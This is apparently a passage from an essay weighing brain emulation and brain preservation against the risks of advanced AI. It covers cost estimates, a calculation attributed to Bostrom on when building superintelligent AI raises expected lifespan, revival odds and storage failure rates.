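The 12 months are the assumed building time. The 0.3 months come from a guess that ten years of work by the whole field would save two months, and that an extra $100 million would account for about 15 percent of that saving. The author also estimates only a 1 percent chance that there would be such a moratorium and that emulations would be useful.

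The formula is sound for small savings, so the conclusion depends mostly on the guess of 0.3 months, which may be too low. By the memo's figures, $100 million would pay for a million measurements of plasticity, and learning the plasticity rules is the slowest step in its schedule. If early research halved the building time to six months, the best-case gain would be 25 percent. The author answers that researchers don't yet know which measurements to make, and that a capable AI would soon replace most of what they had done. This is probably right for a programme that collects large amounts of data now, but less so for small experiments to find out which data an emulation needs.

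### Waiting in storage

People who expect to die before uploading exists could have their brains preserved to wait for a later technology, whether it came before or after advanced AI.

Supporters also hope that it would reduce the pressure to build AI quickly. In February 2026, Bostrom examined the choice facing someone who has 40 years left to live, but could expect about 1,400 if a safe superintelligent AI cured ageing. If $p$ is the chance that the AI kills everyone, building it raises that person's expected lifespan as long as

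$$(1-p)\times1{,}400>40,$$

which is true for any $p$ below about 97 percent. The calculation counts only the years of people who are already alive, and Bostrom explored it without recommending that anyone act on it.

If preservation gave the same person a 25 percent chance of reaching those 1,400 years without a rush to build AI, waiting would give them 390 years on average, and the gamble would make sense only if $p$ were below about 72 percent. For most people the chance may be far lower, since few die in circumstances that allow good preservation.

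The chance of revival depends on several conditions. The preserved tissue must contain the person's memories, and someone must keep it safe. Civilisation must survive the arrival of advanced AI and develop a way to read the brain, and somebody must be willing to pay for the revival. If each of these five conditions had an independent 80 percent chance, the chance of meeting all five would be 33 percent. The result would also have to be conscious and be the same person.

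The longer a preserved brain has to wait, the more likely its storage is to fail. If storage had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, a brain would have an 86 percent chance of lasting 15 years, but only a 37 percent chance of lasting until 2125, the median date for a human emulation in the survey of neuroscientists. Early AI would help preserved people by shortening the wait, provided it didn't destroy them and everyone else.

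Preserved people would also have no say in who revived them or why. A writer whom Nectome hired to discuss its work reports that clients can specify events, such as a malicious AI gaining power, that would lead the company to cremate their remains.
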